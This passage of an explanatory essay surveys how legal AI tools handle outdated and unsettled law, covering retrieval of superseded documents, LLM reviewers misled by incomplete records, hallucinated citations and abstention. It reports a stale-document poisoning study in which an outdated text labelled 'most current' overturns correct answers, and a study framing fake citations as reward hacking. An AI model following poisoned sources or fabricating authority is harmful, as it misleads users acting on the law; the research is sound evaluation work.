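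Part of the problem was that the model worked from text extracted from the gazette's multi-column PDFs. The researchers blame extraction errors especially for the poor results on tax law. Earlier systems without language models also depended on the quality of their input. Prior, Hof and colleagues cite Ogawa and colleagues (2008), whose sixteen search patterns reached 99.47 percent accuracy on well-structured Japanese files, and Garofalakis and colleagues (2016), whose system reached 37 percent on Greek PDFs before manual corrections. In France, *Algorithm for Automatic Legislative Text Consolidation* (Etcheverry, 2025) reported a success rate above 63 percent on a difficult bill. A newer model might do better than GPT-4.1-mini, but publishing amendments in a structured format could help just as much.

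### When an outdated text gets through

An error in the record can let an outdated text reach the model. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested how such texts affect answers, using 317 rules or recommendations that had changed, 100 of them legal. They took the questions that a model answered correctly without any document, added a short outdated document, and counted how many answers became wrong.

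On the legal questions, the document overturned 62 percent of the correct answers from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 61 percent of those from the 72-billion version. For Llama 3.1, it overturned 20 percent from the 8-billion version and 35 percent from the 70-billion version, so the larger models were no safer. These models date from 2024, but newer ones can be misled too. On medical questions, an outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct answers.

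The prompt used to produce the legal figures labeled the document "most current" and instructed the model to follow it over prior knowledge. Without the label or the instruction, the smaller models still lost 30 to 37 percent of their correct answers on medical questions, compared with 66 to 75 percent when instructed to follow the document. Legal tools often include a similar instruction because it makes models less likely to invent law, but it also makes any error in the supplied text more harmful.

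Showing the dates alone helped little. In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same document twice, once with a question date on which it was still valid and once with a later date. The two larger models switched to the new answer in only 6 and 7 of 50 cases. When the document also stated when it had stopped applying, they switched in at least 47. A legal database should therefore tell the model when each version stops applying, not just when it was published.

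The researchers also tried ranking search results partly by how recent they were. This reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top. Favoring recent results would also be wrong for the driver's case, where the older text applies.

### Do model reviewers check that a source is current?

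Developers can have a second language model review an answer before the user sees it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether such reviewers notice when an answer cites a document that has been replaced. The paper used internet standards instead of laws because their publisher keeps an exact record of which standard replaced which.

The reviewers saw the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new standards. When they also had a correct record of which standards had been replaced, they caught 47 or 48 of 48 outdated citations, but a program that only looked up citations in the record would have caught all of them. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each reviewer caught.

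| Reviewer | No record | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record says "in force", with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

All four reviewers did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. They made no comment on most of the answers they missed. Relying on an official-looking record is reasonable, and it spared the reviewers some false alarms about older standards that were still valid. But a reviewer that relies on the record can't catch its mistakes, and a second check would be most useful when the record is wrong. With the warning, three of the reviewers regained most of their catches, but their false alarms also returned.

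Checking laws is likely to be harder than checking internet standards. A new standard usually repeats much of the old one's summary, which makes the replacement easy to spot, while an amendment may look nothing like the act it changes. Shah and colleagues first tried the test on Indian rules for rooftop solar power, using an amendment record that an AI had extracted from 111 documents. They excluded this trial from their main results because human reviewers disagreed with the AI-built answer key in 18 of 60 cases.

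### Why a date filter doesn't work for precedents

Suppose a federal court in Oregon has to decide in 2026 whether a secret recording made in September 2023 was lawful. A filter set to the date of the recording would return the Ninth Circuit's July 2023 opinion, which declared Oregon's ban on such recordings invalid and still stood at the time. But the court would ordinarily follow the 2025 ruling that upheld the ban, because courts generally apply their current reading of the law to earlier events. The person who made the recording might separately argue that they relied on the old opinion.

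A precedent's status can also depend on a chain of other cases, which Di Florio and colleagues include in their logical model of precedent. Suppose case A contradicts an earlier case B that was binding on the court. A is then *per incuriam*, meaning that the court overlooked or disregarded authority it had to follow, and A doesn't bind later courts. If someone discovers that case C had overruled B before the court decided A, then A is binding after all, and its status in the database changes without a new ruling.

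Researchers have built only parts of a system that could handle this. The tests by Zhang and colleagues and by Demir and Canbaz cover one part, reading a later decision once someone has found it.

Cymbler and colleagues linked 32,034 French court decisions to the version of each tax article in force on the date of the decision. In an audit, 98 to 99 percent of the links were correct. With such links, a tool could warn users when a ruling interprets wording the legislature has since changed. The links don't show whether a later court has rejected the ruling.

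*RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* suggests combining dates with the network of citations between cases to determine when a precedent stopped being valid. None of these studies measured how well a complete system of that kind works. Prior and colleagues leave open whether their German results would hold in common-law countries, where much of the law changes through court decisions.

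## Taking settled questions for open ones, and open for settled

An AI that misses a ruling may get the law wrong, and it may also be wrong about whether the law is settled. The second mistake causes a different harm, because people act on whether the law is settled. People who hear that courts disagree may wait, find a lawyer, or take a chance on the more convenient view, which they would have no reason to do if they heard a definite yes or no.

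### Where the two errors come from

| Error | Failures that cause it | How it wrongly permits an act | How it wrongly refuses one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a settled question for open | Missing the ruling that resolved a conflict; giving a lower court's ruling equal weight; inventing a contrary ruling | The act is unlawful, but the AI sees a respectable argument for it and goes ahead | The act is lawful, but the AI holds back because of a doubt that no longer exists |
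| Taking an open question for settled | Missing the ruling that created a conflict or withdrew the only authority; inventing a ruling that answers the question; treating a lower court's ruling as binding | The AI takes the act to be plainly lawful and gives no warning that a court may disagree | The AI takes the act to be plainly unlawful and refuses something that courts may allow |

The table leaves out cases where an AI correctly treats a question as settled but gives the opposite of the right answer. Most errors about amended statutes are of this kind.

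Missing a ruling on Oregon's recording law could lead a model to either error. The Ninth Circuit issued an opinion against the law, vacated that opinion, and later upheld the law. A model with a knowledge cutoff in autumn 2024 would miss the final ruling, so today it would call a settled question open. A model with a cutoff in autumn 2023 would also miss the order vacating the opinion, so in the summer of 2024 it would have called the question settled when it was open.

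Invented authority can also make an open question look settled or a settled one look open. Among the answers that Magesh and colleagues graded, one from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research cited a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that supposedly made certain deadlines "jurisdictional", which would mean that a court has no power to excuse a late filing. The nearest real authority is a Supreme Court decision that deadlines under a related rule are not jurisdictional. That decision makes the tool's claim unlikely to be right but doesn't quite rule it out, so the tool presented as settled a question that the real sources had left slightly open. In another answer, the same tool reported that Nebraska's highest court had reversed *Millbrook v. United States*, a U.S. Supreme Court decision on when people can sue the federal government over wrongs by its officers. No state court can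 reverse the U.S. Supreme Court, and the Nebraska decision doesn't cite *Millbrook*. A user who believed the tool would think that a settled federal question was open again.

If the AI gives a lower court's ruling the same weight as a conflicting ruling from a higher court, settled law looks contested. If its search finds only the lower court's ruling, the AI may treat that ruling as binding and the question as settled, although other judges of the same rank are free to disagree.

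How much harm each error does depends on how the AI handles doubt. If an agent stops and asks a person whenever the law is open, taking settled law for open wastes time and delays lawful work, but it doesn't make the agent break the law. Taking open law for settled is more dangerous for this agent, because it doesn't stop to ask. If an agent may instead act on any reasonable reading of unclear law, taking settled law for open creates a loophole, because the agent can find a "reasonable reading" that allows an act the courts have already ruled out.

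### Lapham v. Walgreen and the district courts

The Family and Medical Leave Act gives American employees leave for reasons such as caring for a sick child, and forbids employers to retaliate against them for taking it. Employers often have several reasons for firing someone, so courts need a standard of causation. Under the "motivating factor" standard, an employee wins if the leave was one of the reasons. Under the "but-for" standard, she must prove that she would have kept her job if she hadn't taken or requested leave.

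Doris Lapham took leave from Walgreens on and off to care for her son, who has epilepsy. The company fired her, citing poor performance, insubordination and dishonesty. The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, ruled for Walgreens on December 13, 2023. According to Justia's summary, *Lapham v. Walgreen Co., No. 21-10491 (11th Cir. 2023)* (2023), the court held that but-for causation is the proper standard for claims like hers.

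Three or four months later, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the standard in that circuit. It answered that the Eleventh Circuit "has not definitively ruled". It cited *Lapham* as an example of "some courts" that apply the but-for standard, and two district court decisions from 2019 and 2020 for the other view. The search had found the ruling that settles the question, but the answer presented it as one opinion among three. District judges in the circuit have to follow *Lapham*, so their older decisions no longer count against it. The tool could have ranked the decisions from their citations alone, because *Lapham*'s citation refers to a series that publishes appeals court decisions and the other two contain the abbreviation "U.S. Dist."

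The mistake is easy to understand, because federal circuits disagree on the same question. According to the law firm Locke Lord (2024), the Second, Third and Ninth Circuits had adopted the motivating factor standard, and the Sixth had gone back and forth. The question was therefore settled in opposite ways for employees in Miami and New York, and unsettled for an employee in Ohio. *Eleventh Circuit Deepens Circuit Split Over Causation Standard for FMLA Retaliation Claims*, an article by the law firm Proskauer, reports both that the ruling "firmly established" the causation standard within the circuit and that it deepened the split between circuits. A model that picked up only the second point would wrongly treat the question as open in Florida because it is open nationally.

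Suppose an AI agent in the personnel department of a Georgia company has to decide whether to process a dismissal. The company would dismiss the employee for her record alone, but her manager has also complained about her leave. Under *Lapham* she would probably lose a retaliation claim. An agent that considered the standard undecided might wrongly hold up the dismissal. If the employee asked a chatbot about her chances and it made the same mistake, she might spend money on a lawsuit that she could win only under the other standard.

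The graders classified the tool's answer as a hallucination but didn't count this kind of mistake separately, so we can't tell from the study how often the tools called settled law undecided.

### Rahimi: wrong in April, right in June

Since 1994, federal law has banned people under certain domestic-violence restraining orders from having guns. A Texas court issued such an order against Zackey Rahimi in 2020, on evidence that he had assaulted his girlfriend and fired a gun as she fled. Police later searched his house and found two firearms, according to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*. Rahimi argued that the ban violated the Second Amendment.

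The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, at first affirmed Rahimi's conviction because binding precedent had upheld the ban, according to the gun-control group Everytown. Those precedents used a balancing test that considered public safety, among other things. On June 23, 2022, in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*, the Supreme Court told courts to look to history instead. The Fifth Circuit then reopened the case and threw out the conviction in early 2023. It called Rahimi hardly "a model citizen" but found no historical justification for the ban, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. The government petitioned the Supreme Court on March 17, 2023, and the justices heard the case that November, according to the docket on SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Rahimi*. They reversed the Fifth Circuit 8–1 on June 21, 2024.

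Suppose someone in Texas asks whether the government can ban a person under such an order from having a gun. The table shows how models would answer if they knew all the law up to their cutoff and applied it correctly.

| Knowledge ends | Latest development the model knows of | Answer | Right after June 21, 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Binding precedent upholds the ban | Yes | Yes, but for outdated reasons |
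| Autumn 2022 | *Bruen* replaces the test behind that precedent | Unclear | No |
| Summer 2023 | The Fifth Circuit holds the ban unconstitutional | No | No |
| Early 2024 | The Supreme Court has heard the government's appeal | No, but this may change soon | No, but the user has a warning |
| Autumn 2024 | The Supreme Court upholds the ban | Yes | Yes |

The model with the oldest training data gives a better answer today than one whose data runs a year later. Newer data improves answers on average, but if the data ends after a ruling and before its reversal, including that ruling can make the model's answer wrong. A person under a restraining order who asked the summer 2023 model today would get the answer that he may keep his gun, and could commit a federal crime by relying on it.

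When Magesh and colleagues tested Ask Practical Law AI in March or April 2024, it answered that someone under a domestic-violence restraining order can be prohibited from buying a firearm in the Fifth Circuit. The graders correctly marked this wrong because the circuit's 2023 ruling that this prohibition was unconstitutional was still in force. About two months later, a Supreme Court decision made the answer roughly right. That doesn't count in the tool's favor, since the article it cited reported the Fifth Circuit's ruling.

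Even a fully accurate answer in April 2024 would have been risky to act on. By the usual definition the question was settled, because a Fifth Circuit ruling controlled it. But the petition had been on the public docket for a year, so anyone could have known that the Supreme Court might overturn that ruling within months. Before an AI does something irreversible, it needs to check whether a higher court is reviewing the ruling it relies on.

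Even the final ruling leaves some questions open. An Associated Press report published by Fortune (2024) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the opinion, as saying that the law uses "common sense". The holding is narrow. It allows the government to temporarily disarm someone whom a court has found to pose a credible threat to another person's safety, and it does not mention people under orders that lack such a finding. The plain "yes" in the last row of the table is therefore safe for someone in Rahimi's position, but for someone else it could present an open question as settled.

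### India's recalled ruling

In 2018, India's Parliament amended the Specific Relief Act, which covers court orders to carry out a contract instead of paying damages for breaking it. Judges previously had discretion over these orders, but the amendment requires them to grant the orders, with some exceptions. In *Katta Sujatha Reddy v. Siddamsetty Infra Projects* (2022), the Supreme Court of India held that the amendment does not apply to contracts made before it took effect. The Court recalled that judgment after a review in late 2024, which reopened the question.

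*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three chatbots on 60 scenarios, one of them built around the recalled ruling. Fifty scenarios covered long-established contract law, and ten covered specific relief and the amendment. The chatbots were ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), the free version of Perplexity (which searches the web) and Meta AI inside WhatsApp, all tested in early 2026 through their ordinary user interfaces. Each chatbot had to give a verdict, the statute it relied on and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

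The researchers also defined a high-confidence error rate:

rate = (wrong verdicts with a confidence of 9 or 10) ÷ (all verdicts)

| | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all 60 scenarios | 53 | 46 | 41 |
| Correct, ten on specific relief and the amendment | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Average confidence | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| Wrong with a confidence of 9 or 10 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| High-confidence error rate | 6.7% | 15.0% | 31.7% |

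In the scenario about the recalled ruling, the answer key required a chatbot to recognize that the 2022 judgment no longer stood, but Meta AI treated the matter as settled and rated its confidence at 10. Someone with an older contract who relied on that answer might give up a claim that a court could still allow. In another scenario, Perplexity invented a seven-day "cure period" despite its web search. The amended law requires at least 30 days' written notice before a buyer hires someone else to do the work and bills the seller for it.

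All 19 of Meta AI's wrong verdicts came with a confidence of 9 or 10, so its scores gave users no warning. ChatGPT's low rate of confident errors is only partly reassuring, because it is mainly due to ChatGPT making fewer errors. Its average confidence was the highest of the three, and four of its seven errors came with a score of at least 9. John and colleagues acknowledge that the rate measures the risk of confident errors and is not a formal measure of calibration.

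The evidence about the amendment is thin. It comes from only ten questions, one of which the researchers label a control because it tests older law. They describe a steep drop in accuracy on this group, but each chatbot got only one fewer right than in the group on damages and contract terms, which had nothing to do with the amendment. They propose "precedent overfitting", in which the number of older judgments outweighs a recent statute, but say they can't establish this from outside the models. This explanation also fits the recalled ruling poorly, because that judgment came four years after the amendment. Not knowing about the 2024 recall would be enough to explain Meta AI's answer.

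The prompt also encouraged certainty by telling the chatbots to act as a "Senior Jurist" with the rank of a Supreme Court justice and provide "a definitive verdict". A chatbot that answered "the law is unsettled" would have matched the answer key but arguably disobeyed the prompt. The prompt excuses Meta AI's verdict more than its confidence score, since it could have given the same verdict with a confidence rating of 4.

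John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students, of whom 300 had seen an AI cite a case that doesn't exist. Those who had seen several such citations rated how often they check AI answers at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had seen none. The sample wasn't random, and the students rated themselves. But a student who checked only that *Katta Sujatha Reddy* exists would not have learned of the recall.

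### Pressure toward a single answer

Some legal questions stay open no matter how much anyone knows, because the words of the law allow more than one reading. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue that language models tend to hide this ambiguity. They call it "ambiguity collapse" when a term has several legitimate readings and a model settles on one, bypassing the debate through which people would normally choose.

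*Snell* was an insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Landscaping can mean making a plot of land look better, looking after its plants or changing the shape of the ground, and the trampoline fits some of these meanings better than others. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. It answered that installing such a trampoline can be part of landscaping, but other prompts produced the opposite answer. A judge who picks one meaning has to give reasons, which the losing side can attack on appeal. A chatbot's plain "yes" looks like a fact about English, so a reader may not notice that it depends on choosing one meaning over the others.

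Gur-Arieh and colleagues give several reasons why models treat open legal questions as settled. Training penalizes hedging, and Kalai and colleagues make the same point about how developers grade models. Companies often use models to sort cases into fixed categories, which leaves no room for "it depends". Chat windows encourage exchanges of one question and one answer. Older software without a language model also has the last two problems. The IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant has taxpayers answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether an expense was "necessary". Some may rely on the result and learn only later that courts disagree about it.

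The paper's argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how often collapse happens. The paper also acknowledges that a model often has to choose a reading to be useful. A user who asks whether a trampoline is covered wants to know what to do next, and a list of possible meanings won't help much without an estimate of which one a court would choose. The *Lapham* answer shows that AI tools can also make the opposite mistake of treating a settled question as open. A tool that writes from a stack of search results can easily report that "some courts hold this, others hold that", even when the courts aren't of equal rank.

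*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the tendency. The study gave five models clauses from real confidentiality agreements, each with a claim, and asked whether the clause proved the claim, contradicted it or did neither. For example, one clause allowed the recipient to use information only for the purpose the other party had disclosed it for. That doesn't prove that the recipient may use it only for purposes "stated in the Agreement", because the agreement might not state the purpose.

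The right answer was "neither" for 295 of the 610 examples, but the models gave a definite answer to many of these when they answered directly. The published error rates imply that DeepSeek-V3.2 did so for about 35 percent of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for about 64 percent and the small Llama 3.1 8B for about 73 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models fill gaps with assumptions the text doesn't state. The opposite mistake, answering "neither" when the clause did prove the claim, was less common in all five models.

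Part of this gap comes from the strict standard. The researchers counted a claim as proved only if it followed by formal logic, and they changed 71 labels from "proved" to "neither" for that reason. Contract lawyers might agree with the models on some of these. The two annotators agreed on only 81 percent of the examples. The test also involved no case law, so it is at most an analogy for a model that answers despite having too few authorities.

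In a second experiment in the same study, the models translated each example into formal logic and reasoned from that. The share of all examples in which DeepSeek wrongly found a claim proved fell from 12.1 to 2.9 percent, but the share in which it answered "neither" when the clause did prove the claim rose from 9.8 to 26.2 percent. Its overall accuracy fell slightly. Claude's overall accuracy rose from 63 to 83 percent, although it too answered "neither" more often when the clause proved the claim. Making a model more willing to call a question open is therefore not an improvement in itself, because it may only replace one kind of error with the other.

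### When one model gives both answers

Asking a model the same question many times might reveal uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models from 2024 this way, using 500 federal appeals in which the three judges had split two to one. OpenAI's o1 condensed each appeal into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, and changed the names to keep the models from recalling the outcome. Each model then answered each question 20 times at temperature zero. A question counted as unstable for a model if its 20 answers did not all name the same winner.

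Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4 percent. On a subset of 50 questions, o1, which can't run at temperature zero, was unstable on 14. The test needs many runs per question because a few would miss much of the instability. If a model favors one side 90 percent of the time, five runs will all agree in 59 percent of cases, while 20 runs will all agree in only 12 percent.

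A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. In each pair, the model had weighed the arguments differently. One question depended on whether a limit on commercial speech was "no more extensive than is necessary". A model sometimes found that the limit met this standard and upheld it, and sometimes found that it did not and struck it down. One would expect this if the law were open, since a vague standard allows both results.

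But most of the instability is specific to each model, which suggests that unsettled law is not the main cause. If it were, the three models should have been unstable on mostly the same questions, yet the correlations between their stability scores were only 0.12 to 0.18. Something in the questions does seem to contribute, since all three models were unstable on 24 questions, about twice the 11.5 expected by chance. Some of the instability may have nothing to do with law. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that servers may round numbers differently or run calculations in a different order, and Gemini was less stable on longer questions.

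A stable answer doesn't prove that the law is settled, either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the same winner in all 20 runs on each of 447 questions that had divided a panel of judges. Yet its answers matched the court's decision only 53 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Asking a second model doesn't solve this. Pairs of models gave the same answer 70 to 79 percent of the time, more often than any of them matched the courts, perhaps because they had similar training or because o1's summaries favored one side. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that agreement between models can be worse than disagreement, because it makes a contested reading look like the only one.

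Missing knowledge can also make a model give the same answer every time. A model trained on the Ninth Circuit's 2023 opinion and nothing later could classify Oregon's recording law as invalid in all 20 runs. Disagreement between runs therefore shows that the model is uncertain, but is only weak evidence that the legal question is open.

Inconsistency between a model's verdicts may be a more useful sign of an open question when the model has the whole rule in front of it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content moderation system that judges each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, it sends the post to the people who write the policy. No outside court ruling settles what a moderation policy means, so inconsistent verdicts probably point to unclear wording. On a legal question, they may only mean that the model hasn't found the controlling case.

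Researchers would have to test both open and settled questions to find out how well instability separates them, but the 500 appeals were all hard cases. The appeals are also an imperfect sample of open questions. Judges can disagree about how to apply the law to messy facts even when the law is clear, and publishing each decision may have settled the question for its own circuit.

### How much an empty search proves

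An AI with a search tool can look for conflicting rulings directly. How much it learns from finding one or finding none depends on how often the search is wrong. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that 20 percent of the legal questions an AI receives are open. When a question is open, its search finds the conflict 70 percent of the time. When a question is settled, the search still reports a conflict 5 percent of the time, perhaps because it gives an old district court ruling too much weight, as in the *Lapham* answer. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a question is open after a search that found no conflict:

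P(open | no conflict found) = (0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 7 percent

The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 questions. The last row shows the result if false conflicts arise in 17 percent of settled questions instead of 5 percent.

| Questions | Search reports a conflict | Search reports none |
|---|---|---|
| 200 open | 140 | 60 |
| 800 settled, 5% false conflicts | 40 | 760 |
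| 800 settled, 17% false conflicts | 136 | 664 |

With false conflicts at 5 percent, 140 of the 180 reported conflicts are real, or 78 percent. At the higher rate, only 140 of 276 are real, or 51 percent, so a reported conflict is almost as likely to be false as real. When a search finds no conflict, the chance that the question is open rises only from 7 to 8 percent at the higher rate. Missing more real conflicts has a larger effect on that chance. If the search found 40 percent of them instead of 70, with false conflicts still at 5 percent, it would nearly double, from 7 to 14 percent.

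The chance that a question is open after an empty search also depends on the subject. If half of all questions in a field were open, as might be true of a new field with few rulings, that chance would be 24 percent. An AI that used the 7 percent figure everywhere would be far too confident that questions are settled in the areas where courts have decided least.

Searching again helps only if the second search could find what the first missed. If a second, independent search also finds nothing, the chance that a conflicting ruling exists falls from 7 to about 2 percent. But if the first search missed the ruling because the database doesn't contain it, the second will miss it too, and the chance stays at 7 percent.

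Bayes' rule can also estimate how much repeated answers reveal about whether a question is open. This estimate treats the 500 split appeals as typical open questions and assumes, generously, that a model never changes its answer on a settled one. If 20 percent of questions are open, 20 identical answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet would lower the chance that a question is open only to 18 percent, because the model rarely changed its answer even on hard questions. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure would be 11 percent. Under the same assumption, a changed answer would prove that a question is open, but nobody has tested the assumption. If Gemini also changed its answer on a quarter of settled questions, a changed answer would raise the chance that the question is open from 20 percent to just 34 percent.

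## When to answer, search again or decline

An AI that has to say whether an act is lawful can answer with what it has, search for more information, or decline. Researchers use the term abstention for declining because there aren't sufficient grounds to answer. The idea is older than language models, and *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) cites work on it going back to 1970. In the simplest version, a program scores its confidence in each answer and withholds any answer that scores below a threshold. This works only if wrong answers tend to get low scores, and wrong answers based on stale law often don't.

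### Confidence and repeated answers

The easiest signal to get is the model's own rating of how sure it is. In a pilot on 1,000 questions about court holdings, Demir had GPT-6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, rate its confidence from 0 to 100. When none of the listed holdings was right, the model still picked one 60 percent of the time, and its confidence in those wrong picks averaged 91. Declining every answer rated below 90 still removed many of the wrong picks, but finding a threshold that works requires questions with known answers.

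Asking the same question several times catches a different kind of mistake. A model that guesses the volume number of a case will often guess another number next time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 15 answers to each question and separated the errors that varied from those that stayed the same. They tested a detector based on disagreement between answers, scoring it by how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, so random guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the errors that varied but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the others. That difference is partly true by definition, since the detector relies on disagreement and there is none when all the answers agree. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer errors that varied but about as many that stayed the same. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the questions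 were about trivia and science.

Stale law tends to produce the same error each time a model is asked, because all of the model's answers depend on the same training text and cutoff. A model trained before 2025 could answer 20 times that the German tenant's objection needs a handwritten signature. High confidence in that answer would be reasonable, since that was the rule in nearly all of the model's training text.

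In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's uncertainty reveals outdated answers, using questions about who holds a post or owns a company. Detectors based on uncertainty, including one that compares repeated answers, scored 0.49 to 0.57 at spotting facts that had changed since training. A screen for high uncertainty missed 55 percent of the outdated answers, and the models gave 31 percent of them with more confidence than the typical correct answer. Invented names were easier to catch because the models were noticeably less certain of them. Low confidence may therefore be a better sign of fabrication than of stale law, although the six models were small and none of the questions concerned law.

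A second model helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. In Tan and colleagues' study, one model kept repeating an error on some questions, and a larger model from another developer repeated the same error on only 9.6 percent of them. The overlap is probably much greater for stale law, since any two models trained before an amendment will have learned the old rule.

Elbadry and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, and it scored 0.83 to 0.95 at spotting changed facts. A model can't contain news from after its training, so the classifier may be detecting the kinds of facts that often change. If so, it might flag an unstable area of law but not a particular amendment. The classifier also needs access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

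### Dates, conflicts and missing sources

Software can compare the date of the act with the model's cutoff before the model writes anything. It has to allow a generous margin, because a model's knowledge can become sparse many months before the stated cutoff, and Pęzik and colleagues found that several models have more than one partial cutoff. For a model trained in 2024, this comparison flags the tenant's email of February 2025 for a search. It doesn't flag the German driver's blood sample of March 2017, although the model might apply a later rule to it. A search may therefore be necessary even when the act took place long before the cutoff.

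A conflict between the model's memory and a retrieved text is also a warning, but it is easy to miss. Ahmed and colleagues found that models followed an up-to-date document in 97 to 100 percent of trials and often followed an outdated one too. Sometimes a model identified a document as superseded and followed it anyway. The final answer will therefore usually match the document, even when the model would have answered differently without it. To detect the conflict, a system has to record the model's answer before the search and compare it with the answer after.

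In the tenant's case, the earlier answer would be that a signature is required, and the later one that an email is enough. Either the memory or the document could be out of date, so the system needs to find out when each rule applied. Both answers may be stale even if they agree.

The last signal is a citation that the system can't find. Liu and colleagues had AI agents check excerpts from legal briefs that contained 132 correct citations with no match in CourtListener, the free case database. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 percent of these citations as hallucinated. One running GPT-5 looked elsewhere more often and flagged 25.0 percent. The system should therefore treat a missing match as "not verified" until it has tried a second source.

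Asking a model without search to support its answer with a case is a poor test, because the request encourages fabrication. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared raw models with versions trained further to be assistants. Asking for citations changed the fabrication rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the assistant versions than in the raw models. The effect appeared in law, science and medicine, and a comparison with requests for equally long answers without citations showed that length didn't explain it.

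### When the right authority is missing

Most tests of legal AI include the right authority among the choices, but a real search often fails to find it. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, October 2026) tests what models do when the right authority is missing. It uses 5,314 passages from CaseHOLD, a larger dataset drawn from US court opinions. In each passage the court cites a case, and the model is asked which of five holdings the court gave for that case. The four wrong choices are similarly worded holdings from other cases.

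In 1,670 randomly chosen questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with the most similar one from elsewhere in the test, below a similarity limit meant to exclude near-duplicates. This made a sixth option, "none", the right choice. The replacements were about as similar to the correct holding as CaseHOLD's usual wrong options, so they weren't unusually tempting. In one passage, a court declines to create a remedy that looks fairer in hindsight and cites *In re Bernal*. All six chatbot models chose the replacement holding, a remark about claims "not timely raised".

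The study also covered four decision models, which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The company TypeSafe released the first of them, Jev, in September 2026.

| Model | Correct on the original test | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision models** | | | |
| Jev | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
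| d1-ultra | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| **Chatbot models** | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

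Accuracy on the original test is a poor predictor of how cautious a model is. Pplx-decider and Gemini scored almost the same on that test, but pplx-decider picked a wrong holding far more often than Gemini when the right one was missing. Jev was the most cautious, but it also rejected more than a quarter of the questions that had a right answer.

Demir then paired Gemini with pplx-decider, accepting an answer only when both chose the same option and sending all other questions to a person. On the 3,720 questions in this comparison, wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 percent. Needless reviews, where a question went to a person even though the right holding was on the list, rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. The second model added only about 1 percent to the cost.

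The pairing works because the two models often make different mistakes, even though pplx-decider is not cautious by itself. The pairing rejected some of Gemini's right answers, but the share of correct results hardly changed (78.5 percent before, 78.0 after) because sending a question to a person counts as correct when no listed holding was right. In almost one question in ten, both models chose the same wrong holding.

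A separate check also helped in tax law. In *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), one model call answered the question, while a second looked for contradictions in the supplied facts and could block the answer. The system abstained in 70 to 83 percent of the cases where it should have, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell by at most 5.1 points.

Demir used a single prompt for the chatbot models, which might behave differently with another. The test also covers only one way authority can be missing. If a later court has overruled a real holding, both models in a pair could still recognize the holding and agree.

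In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) built a similar test from South Korean fire-safety rules. One question asks how to measure a floor area, but the fire-safety decree leaves the method to a building decree. When the model sees only the fire-safety decree, the right response is that the question can't be answered. Models with extra training on the field were more likely to make up an answer. A specialized legal model may therefore be worse at detecting a missing provision.

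### Five checks, in order

Suppose an AI tells the employee in Portland that secret recording is lawful and cites the Ninth Circuit's opinion of July 2023. A system, or a careful reader, could check the answer like this:

1. **Confirm that the source exists.** The name, volume and page must all belong to the same decision. This opinion passes.
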